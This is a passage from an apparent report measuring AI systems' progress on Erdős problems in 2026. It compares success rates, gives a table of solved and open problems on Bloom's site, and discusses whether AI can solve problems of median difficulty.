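Tao's January estimate of 1 to 2% came from a database where volunteers chose which problems to try and how many times. The Gemini study's 1.9% is in the same range, but five of its 13 successes were already published solutions that Aletheia had located. The 0.7% for new results is closer to what most people would call a success rate, and it comes from one system trying each problem once.

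### The count on Bloom's site

Another way to measure progress is to count the problems that are still open, regardless of attempts. The January figures below come from Feng and colleagues, the September figures from Epoch AI, and the October figures from *Erdős problems in the AI era*.

| Date in 2026 | Problems on the site | Solved | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late January | 1,179 | 483 | 696 |
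| 1 September | 1,217 | 565 | 652 |
| 17 October | 1,221 | 576 | 645 |

In less than nine months, the number of solved problems rose by 93, or about 11 a month. The number of unsolved problems fell by only 51, or 7%, because Bloom added 42 problems. The 111 changes from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025 average between five and six a month. The pace therefore roughly doubled, or somewhat less if some of the added problems were already solved when Bloom listed them.

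These totals include solutions by people, and many of the AI contributions were not new proofs. *From Solvers to Research*, a 2026 survey, counted the entries on Tao's wiki up to 30 June. It found 77 problems with an AI-assisted literature search and 184 with a formalization, both larger categories than AI working alone.

The site's count of solved problems also seems to lag behind the actual solutions. It rose by only 11 between 1 September and 17 October, although people had solved 17 of Bloom's 68 problems alone by 29 October. The different end dates may explain part of the gap, but it also takes time for someone to read a proof and update the problem's page.

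### Problems of median difficulty

In January, Tao saw no sign that AI could solve an Erdős problem of median difficulty, meaning one harder than half of those still open. The Gemini study supports this view, since its experts thought the right specialist could easily have answered any question Aletheia settled.

By the autumn his remark was no longer true. Problem #1 is clearly not in the easier half of the list, and it is just one of 17 solved problems from a set that Bloom chose for their difficulty. He estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before September.

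However, a model may still fail to solve a typical open problem. Three quarters of Bloom's selection remained unsolved at the end of October, and GPT-6 Astra had failed all 172 of its completed attempts at 56 of the conjectures. A better test of the median problem would be to run a current model on all roughly 645 remaining problems, as Feng and colleagues did with the 700, and see whether it solves half.
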